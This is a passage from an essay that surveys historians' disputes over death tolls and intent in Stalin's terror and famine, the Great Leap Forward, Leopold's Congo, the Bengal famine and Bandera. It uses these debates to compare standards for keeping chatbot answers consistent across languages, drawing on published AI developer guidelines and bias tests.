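### Stalin's executions

A 1953 police report put the number of people shot in 1937 and 1938 at 681,692. Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993) used it in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* to narrow estimates that had ranged from 500,000 to 7 million. Some Moscow scholars, including Zemskov, had seen such files earlier, but the rules kept them from citing their sources properly.

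The police count leaves out some deaths. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, points out that camp commanders could improve their mortality figures by releasing prisoners who were about to die. A 1943 order even forbade them to count deaths after release. To find a plausible upper limit for 1937–38, Ellman assumed that a quarter of the 644,000 released prisoners had died by the end of 1938:

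850,000 shot + 200,000 dead in custody + 5,000 extra executions for non-political crimes + 161,000 dead after release = 1,216,000

Ellman estimates 950,000 to 1.2 million. The historian Robert Conquest, who relied largely on memoirs and other unofficial accounts, suggested 2 to 3 million. Ellman thinks Conquest described the horror accurately but that his estimate is too high.

Other disagreements are partly about what to count. Rosefielde (1997) attacked Getty and colleagues for claiming that no more than 2 million people died from repression, collectivisation and famine in the 1930s, and gave a best estimate of about 10 million for 1927 to 1938. But Getty and colleagues' figure covers executions and deaths in custody or exile, and expressly leaves out starvation in the famine. Ellman also reports about 10 million excess deaths from all causes for 1926 to 1939, based on census data. If a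 chatbot gave 2 million in one language and 10 million in another, the two figures could therefore cover different causes of death.

### The famine and Stalin's intentions

Historians hold Stalin responsible for the famine of 1932–33 but disagree about what he intended. Getty (2018), in *New Sources and Old Narratives*, rejects the claim that a plan to starve Ukraine has been proven, but says nobody disputes that Stalin was responsible for policies that killed millions.

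Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*, call Stalin's policies ruthless and brutal but find no serious grounds for believing that he consciously starved the peasants. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, disagrees. He suggests that starvation was a cheap substitute for deportation, at least for peasants Stalin regarded as idlers or enemies. Early in 1933 the leadership planned to deport two million people, which the police estimated would cost 1.4 billion roubles. By July the target had fallen to 550,000.

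That is an inference about motive, and no known order states it. Ellman replies that the lack of a document doesn't prove that something didn't happen. He agrees with his opponents that Stalin cared more about industry than about peasants' lives and blamed the peasants for the famine. He also accepts that Stalin didn't plan starvation when he began forcing peasants onto collective farms, and that two good harvests would have prevented the famine almost everywhere. Kuromiya (2008), in *The Soviet Famine of 1932–1933 Reconsidered*, found too little evidence that Stalin caused the famine in order to kill millions.

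Newer statistical work instead examines why so many of the dead were Ukrainian. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, find that Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. They also find that death rates across the Soviet Union rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population, even outside Ukraine, and were unrelated to regional farm productivity. Qian's *The Causes of High Famine Mortality in Ukraine, 1932-33* (2024) attributes 92% of famine deaths in Ukraine to anti-Ukrainian bias in Soviet policy.

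This is strong evidence against the view that bad weather and high farm output explain Ukraine's losses. The 92% figure is less certain than the pattern, because it assumes that biased policy caused the link between ethnicity and mortality. Bias also doesn't imply an intent to exterminate. An earlier abstract of this research, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, concluded that the regime targeted Ukrainians to control grain production, not to wipe them out.

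### What the word "genocide" requires

The 1948 UN Genocide Convention defines genocide as acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Whether the Ukrainian famine fits depends on Stalin's intentions and on how one reads those words.

In 2017 the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick praised Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* for not accepting that the famine was genocide. Applebaum answered that the book argued the opposite. Naimark (2018), in *Applebaum, Fitzpatrick and the Genocide Question*, doubts that the two would disagree much about the facts.

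Naimark thinks the Ukrainian famine was genocide. He concedes that there is little unambiguous evidence that Stalin stated an intent to kill Ukrainian peasants, but argues that historians can infer intent from actions, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in the Bosnian case. The Soviet authorities refused relief, blockaded the Ukrainian countryside, sent starving peasants back to their villages and raised grain quotas. Getty points to evidence on the other side, including secret orders during the famine to cut grain exports and return seed to villages.

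Suny (2018), in *Debating Famine and Genocide*, distinguishes mass killing from the destruction of a people. He argues that the regime mainly wanted grain and never came close to destroying the Ukrainians as a nation, and he classifies the famine as a crime against humanity. *Ukraine and Kazakhstan* (2018) argues, by contrast, that if Stalin meant to destroy even part of a national group, the famine meets the UN definition of genocide.

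More documents might show what Stalin intended, but they couldn't settle how much of a group a ruler must intend to destroy for the word "genocide" to apply. According to Naimark, most genocide scholars have no difficulty with the label, while most historians of the Soviet Union avoid it. By Tucker's test, this split between two professions suggests that their habits and traditions explain part of the disagreement. In a later chapter, *Historiographic Opinion*, Tucker argues that when a free and varied group of historians disagrees, the best explanation is that they have opinions on the matter but not yet knowledge.

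### Counting the dead of the Great Leap Forward

China's official statistics give a death rate of 10.8 per 1,000 people in 1957, before the famine, and rates of 12.0, 14.6, 25.4 and 14.2 in the next four years. Subtracting the 1957 rate from each and adding up the differences gives 23 extra deaths per 1,000. In a population of about 660 million, that is roughly 15 million people.

Local officials failed to register many famine deaths, so most researchers adjust the recorded toll upwards. The American demographer Ansley Coale estimated 27 million deaths in 1984. The historian Cao Shuji used Chinese local histories to reach 32.5 million, and the journalist Yang Jisheng arrived at 36 million after years in provincial archives. Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) puts the toll at 45 million or more. The Chinese mathematician Sun Jingxian attributes most of the missing people to faulty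 household registers and accepts fewer than four million deaths.

The results also depend on how many people would have died without a famine. Raising the assumed normal death rate by 1 per 1,000 lowers the estimated famine toll by about 660,000 a year, or 2.6 million over four years. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda criticised Dikötter for using a normal rate of 10 per 1,000, which he thought implausibly low for such a poor country. A rate of 15 would lower the total by about 13 million.

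Historians also disagree about what Mao intended. Dikötter quotes him telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, another historian of the famine, argues that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. The settled facts reflect badly on Mao even without that remark. After dismissing Peng Dehuai in 1959, he pressed on with the policy, and the worst year of the famine followed.

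Censorship affects this debate too. Yang published his book in Hong Kong, and the authorities ban it in mainland China. Agreement among books that Chinese censors allow is therefore weak evidence for a low death toll. The higher estimates are more credible because researchers in several countries reached them by different methods, though they still differ by many millions.

### Atrocity without a census

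Witnesses with little in common described the violence in Leopold II's Congo, so a shared bias against the king can't explain their agreement. Protestant missionaries reported it, and the British consul Roger Casement documented it in 1904. Leopold then appointed a commission of inquiry, which confirmed the main abuses in 1905 even though it had every reason to clear him.

The evidence for how much the Congo's population fell is far weaker. Nobody had counted the population when Leopold's rule began in 1885, and he had much of his Congo administration's archive burned in 1908. A colonial count in 1924 found about 10 million people. Estimates of the loss therefore depend almost entirely on the population assumed for 1885.

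| Assumed population in 1885 | Implied loss by 1924 |
|---|---|
| 11 million | 1 million |
| 15 million | 5 million |
| 20 million | 10 million |

Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) made the figure of 10 million famous. That figure rests partly on a Belgian commission's 1919 judgment that the population had fallen by half. The Belgian historian Jean Stengers dismissed the early population figures as guesses, and the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson has estimated a fall of one to five million. Only a few people have studied the question in detail, so by Tucker's standard even agreement among them would carry little weight.

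Killings also account for only part of the fall in population. Hochschild himself includes disease, hunger and a collapse in births among the causes, though forced labour made all three worse. He doesn't call the result genocide, because the regime wanted the Congolese as workers and didn't set out to eliminate them, but the historian Robert Weisbord does. An answer about Leopold is wrong if it gives 10 million as an established number of murders or treats doubts about that number as a reason to doubt the atrocities.

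### Churchill and Bengal

Getty ends his essay on the Soviet famine by asking whether Churchill's handling of the Bengal famine made him guilty of intentional genocide. Getty says that more than 4 million Bengalis starved while Britain exported grain from India and diverted Australian grain elsewhere. Most historians of the Bengal famine estimate a lower toll of two to three million deaths, many of them from disease. Getty studies the Soviet Union and raises Bengal mainly as a comparison, which is useful because both famines raise the same question of intent.

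Specialists disagree about whether Bengal was short of food during the famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that the harvest was only a little below normal and that wartime inflation had made rice too expensive for labourers. The historian Mark Tauger replied that the harvest data were unreliable forecasts and that a fungus had ruined much of the crop. Price controls and fair distribution could have saved many people if Sen is right, but if Bengal needed more imported grain, as Tauger's account implies, the cabinet's decisions matter more.

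Madhusree Mukerjee's *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) argues that during the Bengal famine of 1943 Britain had ships to spare and used them to build up stocks for itself and for a later campaign in the Balkans. Arthur Herman, who wrote a joint biography of Churchill and Gandhi, answers that shipping was desperately short and that Churchill did send grain. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more of the blame on Bengal's provincial government, which denied for months that there was a shortage.

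Churchill's remark that Indians bred "like rabbits" was contemptuous, and even his defenders have to explain it, but it doesn't prove that he wanted Indians to starve. In April 1944, after starvation had peaked, he asked President Roosevelt for ships to carry wheat to India, and Roosevelt refused. Someone could conclude that Churchill was guilty of grave neglect and also indispensable in defeating Hitler.

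### The same facts and opposite verdicts

Tucker separates knowledge of the past from interpretations that add moral or political values. His example is the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Two historians could agree on its events, causes and results, yet one could praise it for giving workers security and the other condemn it for weakening self-reliance.

In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, Tucker applies this to a harder case. The German historian Ernst Nolte accepted the evidence for the Holocaust but presented Nazism as a response to Soviet communism. Tucker compares him to a defence lawyer pleading for a lighter sentence after a conviction. Nolte's opponents thought his causal argument was weak and his moral purpose was worse, but they could still use the same evidence to argue with him.

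According to a review of *Our Knowledge of the Past* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Tucker divides knowledge from value too sharply. The famine debate supports this criticism. Davies and Wheatcroft describe hungry peasants as "stealing" grain, and Ellman objects that the peasants had grown it and often regarded the officials who took it as the thieves. Both descriptions fit the same event, and each partly judges who was in the wrong. Wheatcroft (2018) complains that recent work on the famine ignores complex economic explanations and reduces everything to moral judgments.

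The distinction still holds for the question that divides people most about Stalin, which is how many innocent deaths a victory excuses. Historians can't answer that from archives, so a reader who disagrees with a historian about it may be wrong, but not because they lack archival training.

Some historians would say that no weighing is necessary. Getty and colleagues introduce their statistics on the terror by saying that the "destruction of people can have no pros and cons". Someone who believes in individual rights will condemn the shooting of 681,692 people, most without a proper trial, and so will a Christian who holds that innocent life is sacred. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, will also condemn it unless it prevented something worse.

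A defender of Stalin who relies on that exception has to argue that the executions helped win the war, and historians can test that claim. Stalin's purge of the army's commanders makes it very hard to defend. Evidence can therefore refute an argument for a moral verdict without settling which moral standard to apply.

A few people who know all the facts still reject the verdict. Ellman quotes a 1990 interview in which Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, conceded that there had been mistakes but insisted that history had made it necessary to "cleanse the country". Kaganovich had helped to run the terror, so he had a clear interest in defending it.

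The reply works best for particular acts. "The executions of 1937 and 1938 were a crime" follows from the facts under almost any moral view. "Stalin was a bad leader" requires weighing those executions together with the famine, industrial growth and the war, and also depends on what one thinks a leader is for. Many people would say the crimes alone make him a bad leader. They may be right, but this relies on the moral principle that no achievement can make up for mass murder, which historical research can't establish.

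### Writing history across borders

Historians from countries with rival accounts of the past have tried to write about it together. From the late 1990s, Polish and Ukrainian historians held seminars on their countries' wartime conflict and listed the points on which they agreed and differed. Such work doesn't bind politicians, as the crisis of June 2026 shows.

France and Germany went further by producing a common history textbook. A youth parliament proposed it in 2003, and publishers in the two countries released three volumes between 2006 and 2011, with the same content in French and German. The authors found the wars between their countries less divisive than one might expect. They disagreed more about the United States and communism. The French authors tended to be more critical of America and more aware of what communists had done in the Resistance. The textbook presents some of these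 differences to pupils. The project showed that a shared account was possible, but teachers used the book mainly in bilingual classes.

French and German historians had been meeting for decades, and both governments wanted the project to succeed. A commission of Japanese and Chinese historians had a harder task. In its 2010 report, both sides described Japan's war in China as aggression and the killings in Nanjing in 1937 as a massacre. The Chinese paper cited a death toll of 300,000, while the Japanese one gave an upper limit of 200,000 and mentioned estimates as low as 20,000. At China's request, the commission didn't publish its papers on the period after 1945.

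In 2010 a Polish–Russian group published a volume that paired a Polish and a Russian chapter on each difficult subject, including Stalin's pact with Hitler. That November the Russian parliament declared that Stalin had ordered the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn, but Russian state media later raised doubts about this.

The commissions made the most progress on what happened, less on numbers, and the least on questions that bore on a current government's legitimacy. Their agreement is also good evidence in Tucker's sense, because each side accepted facts that were awkward for its own national story. But a joint text can still reflect diplomacy, and governments choose many of the commissions' members. Signed statements of disagreement are therefore reassuring, because they suggest that nobody forced the historians to compromise.

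### What polls and historians' agreement are evidence for

Polls are good evidence of people's attitudes if people can speak freely, but poor evidence of the past events those attitudes are about. Views of Stalin follow nationality so closely that schooling, media and experience of the present war explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian views better than differences in knowledge of the 1930s do.

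Agreement among a varied group of historians working freely is evidence of what happened. A chatbot would mislead its users if it cited that agreement as evidence of what Russians or Ukrainians think. For each question, the table gives both historians' views and evidence of public opinion.

| Question about Stalin | What a poll can show | What agreement among historians can show |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did his police shoot in 1937–38? | How many people know or accept the figure | The approximate number |
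| Did his purge of officers weaken the army? | How many people believe that it did | Whether it probably did |
| Was the famine genocide? | How a nation remembers the famine | Which acts took place, and how strong the evidence of intent is |
| Was he a great leader? | How many people say yes, with that wording | Which of the reasons people give are false |

Historians do have opinions on the last question, and a survey might find a large majority against Stalin. That result would deserve more attention than a poll of people who had never heard of the purged generals, because the historians would be judging the actual record. It would still partly reflect the values of one profession. If historians with very different moral and political views condemned him for the same acts, a shared outlook would be a much less likely explanation for their agreement.

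## Which standard of consistency can be defended

Even if most historians condemn Stalin, a developer still has to decide whether a chatbot should repeat that judgment, and whether it should do so in every language. The table lists five standards a developer could adopt. They differ in which parts of an answer must stay the same when the prompt language changes.

| Standard | Facts and causes | Verdict | Emphasis and explanation |
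|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | Same in every language | Same | Same |
| Local opinion | What the language community believes | The community's most common one | What the community stresses |
| Historians' view | What historians working freely agree on, plus their disputes | The one most historians hold | As in the historical literature |
| No verdict | Same in every language | None, whether the model's own or anyone else's | Same |
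| Common record | Same in every language | Same, or attributed to the people who hold it | May suit the reader |

Answers in two languages should differ in content no more than repeated answers in one language do. The standard can't be word-for-word sameness, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

### The case for and against each standard

Requiring identical answers in every language would treat all users alike. The two relatives in Kharkiv would read the same account of the famine whichever language they used, and auditors could check compliance by translating the answers and comparing them. But a model that wrongly blamed the famine on the weather in every language would also meet this standard. The shared answer would probably be the English one, because models learn from so much more English text. Readers also need different explanations, since many English speakers,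 unlike most Russians, don't know that the NKVD was Stalin's political police.

Local opinion is hard to defend as a standard because it can change without new evidence. Following it has a democratic appeal, since a company in San Francisco has no special right to tell Russians what to think of their own past. But a model that followed the majority in Russia would have started praising Stalin some time between 2012 and 2019, although no new archival evidence had cleared him. Governments that control the media would also gain influence over the model, because state television shapes opinion, the model copies that opinion, and its answers then influence the people pollsters interview next. Polls also cover countries rather than languages, so they don't directly show what speakers of a language think.

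Historians who work freely are a much better guide to what happened. A model that followed them would give the same number of executions in Russian and English and report the dispute about genocide in both. But their expertise doesn't extend to how much a victory weighs against a famine. There also seems to be no systematic survey of historians' verdicts on Stalin, so a developer would have to guess what most of them think.

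A model that gives no verdict leaves the judgment to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, similarly treats forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy. But if someone asks whether it was wrong to shoot hundreds of thousands of people without a proper trial, withholding judgment suggests that the matter is open. OpenAI's rules leave most moral questions to the user, but require models to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. And if models couldn't report other people's verdicts either, they couldn't tell users that Russians and Ukrainians disagree about Stalin today.

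Under the common record standard, answers in different languages have to agree only where evidence can produce agreement. The number of people the police shot shouldn't depend on the language. When asked how to weigh the war against the famine, the model reports who holds which view and why. The standard's weakness is that the model can still choose what to emphasize and whom to attribute views to, and either choice could bring back the difference between languages that the standard is meant to remove.

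### Stalin in Russian and English

Suppose someone asks "Was Stalin a good leader?" in both languages. These invented answers, shortened and all in English, illustrate each standard in turn.

| Standard | Answer to the Russian question | Answer to the English question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | His police shot about 680,000 people in 1937–38, and his policies helped cause a famine that killed millions. Industry grew and the Soviet Union won the war. He was a tyrant. | The same text, translated |
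| Local opinion | He was a stern leader who made the country strong and won the war. | He was a tyrant who killed millions of his own people. |
| Historians' view | His police shot about 680,000 people in 1937–38. Historians hold him responsible for the famine but disagree about whether it was genocide. Most regard him as a brutal dictator. | The same content |
| No verdict | His police shot about 680,000 people in 1937–38, and his policies helped cause a famine that killed millions. Industry grew and the Soviet Union won the war. | The same content |
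| Common record | His police shot about 680,000 people in 1937–38, which was a crime, and his policies helped cause a famine that killed millions. Industry grew and the Soviet Union won the war, though his purge of officers had weakened the army. Most Russians feel positively about him and most Ukrainians negatively. Relatives can apply to see victims' files. | The same facts, the same judgment of the executions and the same report of opinion, followed by an explanation of why the victory of 1945 means so much to Russians |

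Only the standard of matching local opinion leads to opposite verdicts in different languages. The English verdict under that standard is partly a guess, because no poll covers English speakers in all the countries where they live. The verdict attributed to historians is also a guess.

In this case, requiring the same answer in every language looks much like requiring answers that follow historians. But if new files changed the number of executions, only the second standard would require a developer to correct the figure, since the old one could still be the same in every language.

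### Bandera in Ukrainian and Polish

Stepan Bandera led the more radical wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists. In the 1930s a Polish court convicted him over the murder of Poland's interior minister. In June 1941 his followers declared a Ukrainian state in Lviv and promised to work with Nazi Germany, and nationalist militiamen took part in attacks on Jews there. The Germans didn't want a Ukrainian state, so they arrested him and held him until 1944. While he was in custody, his wing formed the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, which killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians in Volhynia and eastern Galicia. A Soviet agent murdered him in Munich in 1959. Historians know of no order from him to kill Poles, but they disagree about how much responsibility he bears as the movement's leader.

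The next table gives invented answers to "Was Bandera a hero?"

| Standard | Answer to the Ukrainian question | Answer to the Polish question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | He wanted an independent Ukraine, but his movement worked with the Nazis and murdered Polish civilians. He was no hero. | The same text, translated |
| Local opinion | Yes. He fought for Ukraine's independence, and the Soviets murdered him for it. | No. His followers slaughtered Poles in Volhynia. |
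| Historians' view | His movement's army killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians while he was in German custody. Historians disagree about his responsibility. | The same content |
| No verdict | He led a movement for an independent Ukraine. It worked with Germany in 1941, and its army later killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians while he was in German custody. | The same content |
| Common record | The facts in the row above, with the killing of civilians called a crime. Many Ukrainians honour him for resisting Soviet rule, while Poles connect him with the massacres, in which many Polish families lost relatives. | The same facts and the same judgment of the killings. Many Ukrainians honour him because his name has come to stand for resistance to Moscow. |

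Identical answers are harder to defend here than for Stalin because the dispute is about values. The model tells both sides "no hero", which presents one side's conclusion as settled. Telling both sides "a hero" would have the same problem.

Local opinion turns out to be ambiguous even within one survey. The nearest Ukrainian figures, from 2025, concern the wartime nationalist groups and not Bandera himself. The most common answer was "hard to say", so a model that follows it should decline to judge. If the developer counts only the 37% who judged the groups positively and the 8% who judged them negatively, the positive share becomes:

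37 ÷ (37 + 8) ≈ 82%

The model should then praise them. The survey can't tell the developer which calculation to use.

Poland and Ukraine still have to deal with each other, so separate accounts may cause problems, even if they seem harmless to the many Ukrainians who think each nation may have its own heroes. When Poland's president stripped Zelensky of his decoration in June 2026, he also threatened to block Ukraine's entry into the European Union. European Pravda reported him saying that Poland would not admit those who failed to renounce a "cult of totalitarianism and violence". A Ukrainian whose chatbot had never mentioned Volhynia might not have understood what he meant.

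### How an accurate answer can mislead

A Russian and an English answer about Stalin could meet the common record standard by containing the same facts and still leave readers with opposite impressions. Suppose the Russian answer has 180 words on factories and the war and 20 on the executions and the famine, while the English answer does the reverse. Neither contains a false sentence, and a study that only recorded which events they mention would find no difference.

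OpenAI's rules list selective emphasis among the ways a model might steer a user. They also treat it as a form of lying to withhold information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth. These rules suggest a workable test in which bilingual readers could read the answer in one language, give their verdict on Stalin, and then read the answer in the other language. If many of them changed their minds, the first answer had left out or buried something important.

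Answers can legitimately differ in emphasis when their readers lack different background knowledge. In the invented answers about Bandera, the Ukrainian reader learns more about why Poles mourn, and the Polish reader learns more about why Ukrainians honour him. Answers that followed local opinion would do nearly the opposite, telling each side more of what it already believes.

A model needs to include the facts that matter to a verdict only when the question calls for a verdict. Someone who asks when Bandera was born doesn't need a paragraph on Volhynia. OpenAI's rules include an example in which a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and they list a lecture on the nation's failings as a violation.

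Attributing opinions can create false balance even when the opinions are reported accurately. An example is "Some people think the executions were necessary, while others call them a crime." The claim that the executions were necessary depends partly on facts, and the evidence is against it. A model should attribute competing value judgments to the people who hold them and answer mistaken factual claims with evidence.

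OpenAI asks its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. For Stalin, these two criteria can conflict. Respect for him is common in Russia, but little evidence supports the claim that his purges helped win the war. The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and views of Stalin differ sharply between Russia and Ukraine.

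A model can also be selective about whose views it reports. An answer in Russian that quotes only a national poll leaves out the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin deported in 1944 and many of whom speak Russian. Saying "Russians respect Stalin" is worse still, because it attributes to all Russians a view held by 59% of them. One more sentence is enough to give the figure, the poll's date and the main dissenting group.

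The standard should also require a model to either state a verdict directly in every language or attribute it in every language. If a model calls the executions "a crime" in English and "a crime in the view of many historians" in Russian, both statements are true, but the Russian one makes the judgment sound more open to dispute.

With these conditions, the common record is the most defensible of the five standards. It handles both cases without forcing one nation's conclusion on another or letting the facts depend on the language. It is also the hardest to audit, because as well as translating and comparing two answers, someone has to decide in advance which facts an answer about Bandera must include. Polish and Ukrainian historians would both need a say in that decision.

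### Can outsiders judge another society's ruler?

A supporter of separate verdicts could object that English speakers shouldn't judge Soviet history by their own values. The British philosopher Bernard Williams developed a limited version of this idea, which he called the relativism of distance, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He distinguished real confrontations between two ways of life from notional ones. In a real confrontation, people on each side could adopt the other's way of life without deceiving themselves or losing touch with reality. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with those lives is notional. Williams thought there was little point in calling such lives right or wrong, although he allowed that judgments of justice might be an exception.

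Williams's argument does not exempt Stalin or Bandera from moral judgment. Both died in the 1950s, children of their victims are still alive, and people still argue about whether to follow their example. Williams also held that distance in space no longer matters, because modern societies are always in contact. On his view, an English speaker's judgment of Stalin and a Pole's judgment of Bandera are both part of real confrontations.

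Miranda Fricker replied in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance* (2010) that historical distance should limit blame but not moral judgment. We can call a past practice wrong without blaming someone who could not have seen that it was, given the moral thinking of the time.

Stalin doesn't have that excuse. The 1936 Soviet constitution barred arrests without a court's decision or a prosecutor's approval and guaranteed the accused a right to a defence. His police also hid the executions, telling families that their relatives had been sentenced to ten years without the right to send letters. People who saw nothing wrong in the shootings would have had less reason to lie about them. The men who killed Poles in Volhynia could also have known better. In November 1942 Andrey Sheptytsky, the head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, had issued a pastoral letter titled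 "Thou Shalt Not Kill".

Fricker's distinction is more useful for older figures. Michael the Brave, who ruled around 1600, bound peasants to the land they worked. A model could call serfdom wrong in both Romanian and Hungarian while leaving open how much blame a ruler of that period deserves. Separating the two judgments would also help with Bandera, since people can agree that the massacres were a crime and still disagree about how much to blame a leader who was in a German prison.

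### Three ways to reflect disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, offers another way to compare the standards. It distinguishes three things a developer might mean by a model that respects different views.

In Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that count as acceptable in public debate. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and M(x) is what the model produces, the condition is:

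M(x) = W(x)

A single response can meet this standard by combining the answers, roughly as the common record does with disputed verdicts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes a suggestion that ordinary post-training is compatible with this aim, because longer replies usually include a few perspectives. Users who want a one-line answer would benefit less.

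Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers, taken together, match those of a target population. Applied to the Russian poll of July 2026, 59% of answers about Stalin would be favourable, about 25% indifferent and 8% negative, with roughly 8% giving no opinion. The chance that two people asking the same question would get different verdicts is:

1 − (0.59² + 0.25² + 0.08² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.58

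Varying a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in a population is useful for simulating a survey, but a student who asks once gets a view picked by chance. The local opinion standard would avoid this by giving everyone the majority view, but the answers would no longer match the population because they would leave out the views of people who dislike Stalin.

In steerable pluralism, the model adopts a particular perspective when something directs it to. A user who asks for a communist's defence of Stalin should get one, and knows that it is one-sided. *Reflections and New Directions* describes adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of this approach. In that case, the user may not have asked for any perspective. Someone who types in Russian has chosen a language, and the model would be guessing which perspective they want.

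*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the question of whether everyone's judgments, a country's or a smaller group's should define success. It identifies a neglected option, presenting the range of reasonable views within one group. A Russian answer about Stalin could describe the respect, indifference and hatred that Russians feel toward him, which would be more informative than a single national verdict. This approach wouldn't settle which views are reasonable, and the developer would still have to check each view's factual claims.

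### Variety among models and within one

Buyl and colleagues reject the idea that models should be neutral. They decline to call the differences they found "bias" because the word implies a neutral position from which a model has strayed, and they argue that people's idea of neutrality depends on their culture and ideology. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's agonistic pluralism, the idea that democracies should let opposed views compete openly instead of suppressing conflict. On this view, it is healthy that powerful models disagree with one another.

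Buyl and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse a legal duty to be neutral, because neutrality has no clear definition. Russia's planned check of models against "traditional values", for example, would let the state decide which values are acceptable. Buyl and colleagues would prefer rules that make developers disclose design choices and that prevent a few companies from controlling the market. They add that their findings may lead governments to support home-grown models, especially for languages with little training text.

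None of this is a good defence of one model giving different answers in different languages. Opponents in Mouffe's sense know about each other and can reply. Someone who reads in Russian that Stalin was a great leader doesn't see the English answer, so the two accounts never compete. The same company also produces both, so influence over public debate is no less concentrated.

A small language community might still gain if a dominant foreign model reflected its outlook, but the model could do that without hiding other outlooks. Buyl and colleagues suggest that developers build models that consumers can openly adjust to an ideological position. Such a model fits Mouffe's theory better than one whose position changes with the language, because the user makes the choice and can reverse it.

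Mouffe also limits the contest to opponents who share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, so a defence of mass shootings has no claim to equal treatment under her theory. Neutrality between values may be impossible to define, but how many people Stalin's police shot is a question of fact.

### What developers' own rules cover

OpenAI comes closest to a published rule on consistency. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, its February 2026 statement on adapting ChatGPT to different countries, allows local versions to change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response must indicate to the user what type of information is missing and why. If a local version dropped comparisons between Stalin and Hitler to comply with Russian law, its responses would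 therefore have to disclose the omission.

The word "balance" would rule out the pair of 200-word answers with opposite emphasis. OpenAI's first pilot, for students in Estonia, may be harder to judge by that standard because it uses local curricula. An Estonian history course would probably spend more time on Stalin's deportations from the Baltic states than a British one. That is reasonable for a course, but it also changes the balance.

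The *Model Spec* ranks its rules by authority, and local versions may not override any rule above the lowest rank, "guideline". The rule requiring an objective point of view ranks one step higher, so local versions cannot override it. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so a local version could avoid the subject of Bandera without breaking the limit on overrides. However, OpenAI separately bans steering users, and it counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a form of steering.

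In one of the document's examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model should write it, but begin by saying that effective leadership isn't necessarily morally good and that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. Refusing the request would break the rules. The example is in English, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a request in Russian should get the same opening.

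OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on objectivity or local versions in two later revisions, from December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision did clarify how models should handle false premises, which would help with a question such as "Why did Stalin's purges strengthen the army?" In March 2026 OpenAI also cited its commitment never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions.

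These promises mostly concern changes that OpenAI makes on purpose, but a language effect can arise unintentionally. An unbalanced Russian answer would still break the objectivity rule, but the company's statement on local versions describes no test that would catch it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

Anthropic takes a less specific approach. In the passage on political topics in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks for factual accuracy, neutral terms and several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". That is close to the common record. But Anthropic also notes that what people consider appropriate may vary across regions and cultures, and it gives no rule for how far an answer may vary with them.

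The constitution also describes an exercise that could fill the gap, in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them. Anthropic introduces it for requests that might be harmful, but it also works well for questions about Stalin. The people asking about him in Russian would include a pensioner in Moscow, a student in Almaty and a refugee from Mariupol, so an answer designed for a typical Russian citizen would serve many of them poorly.

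Anthropic also publishes a test of political balance in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and a model judge checks whether both get equally thorough help. Across 1,350 pairs, four models scored between 94% and 97%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as two other recent Claude models and refused 4.7% of requests.

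A model can score high on this test even if its answers differ greatly between languages. For example, it could write equally polished essays for and against Stalin in both Russian and English, but mention the famine only in the English ones. The test also measures the quality of the help, not whether the essays are true.

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants accurate and balanced political answers for people around the world. But its 2025 test focused mainly on American politics, and Anthropic says it did not assess international contexts. Extending the test would be fairly simple. Testers could request an essay defending Stalin and another criticising him in both languages, then compare the two defences with each other and the two criticisms with each other. The judge would have to check which facts each essay includes as well as its tone, and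 human readers would have to check the judge's assessments.

### Sharing facts without losing local knowledge

Even a developer who adopts the common record may find it hard to train a model to follow it. One common method, cross-lingual alignment, brings a model's internal representations of different languages closer together, so that a fact learned from English text is also available in Ukrainian. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) examines how this can also make answers more alike when they should depend on the user's culture. For example, someone who asks in Polish which number to call in an emergency might get the American number, which is no use to them.

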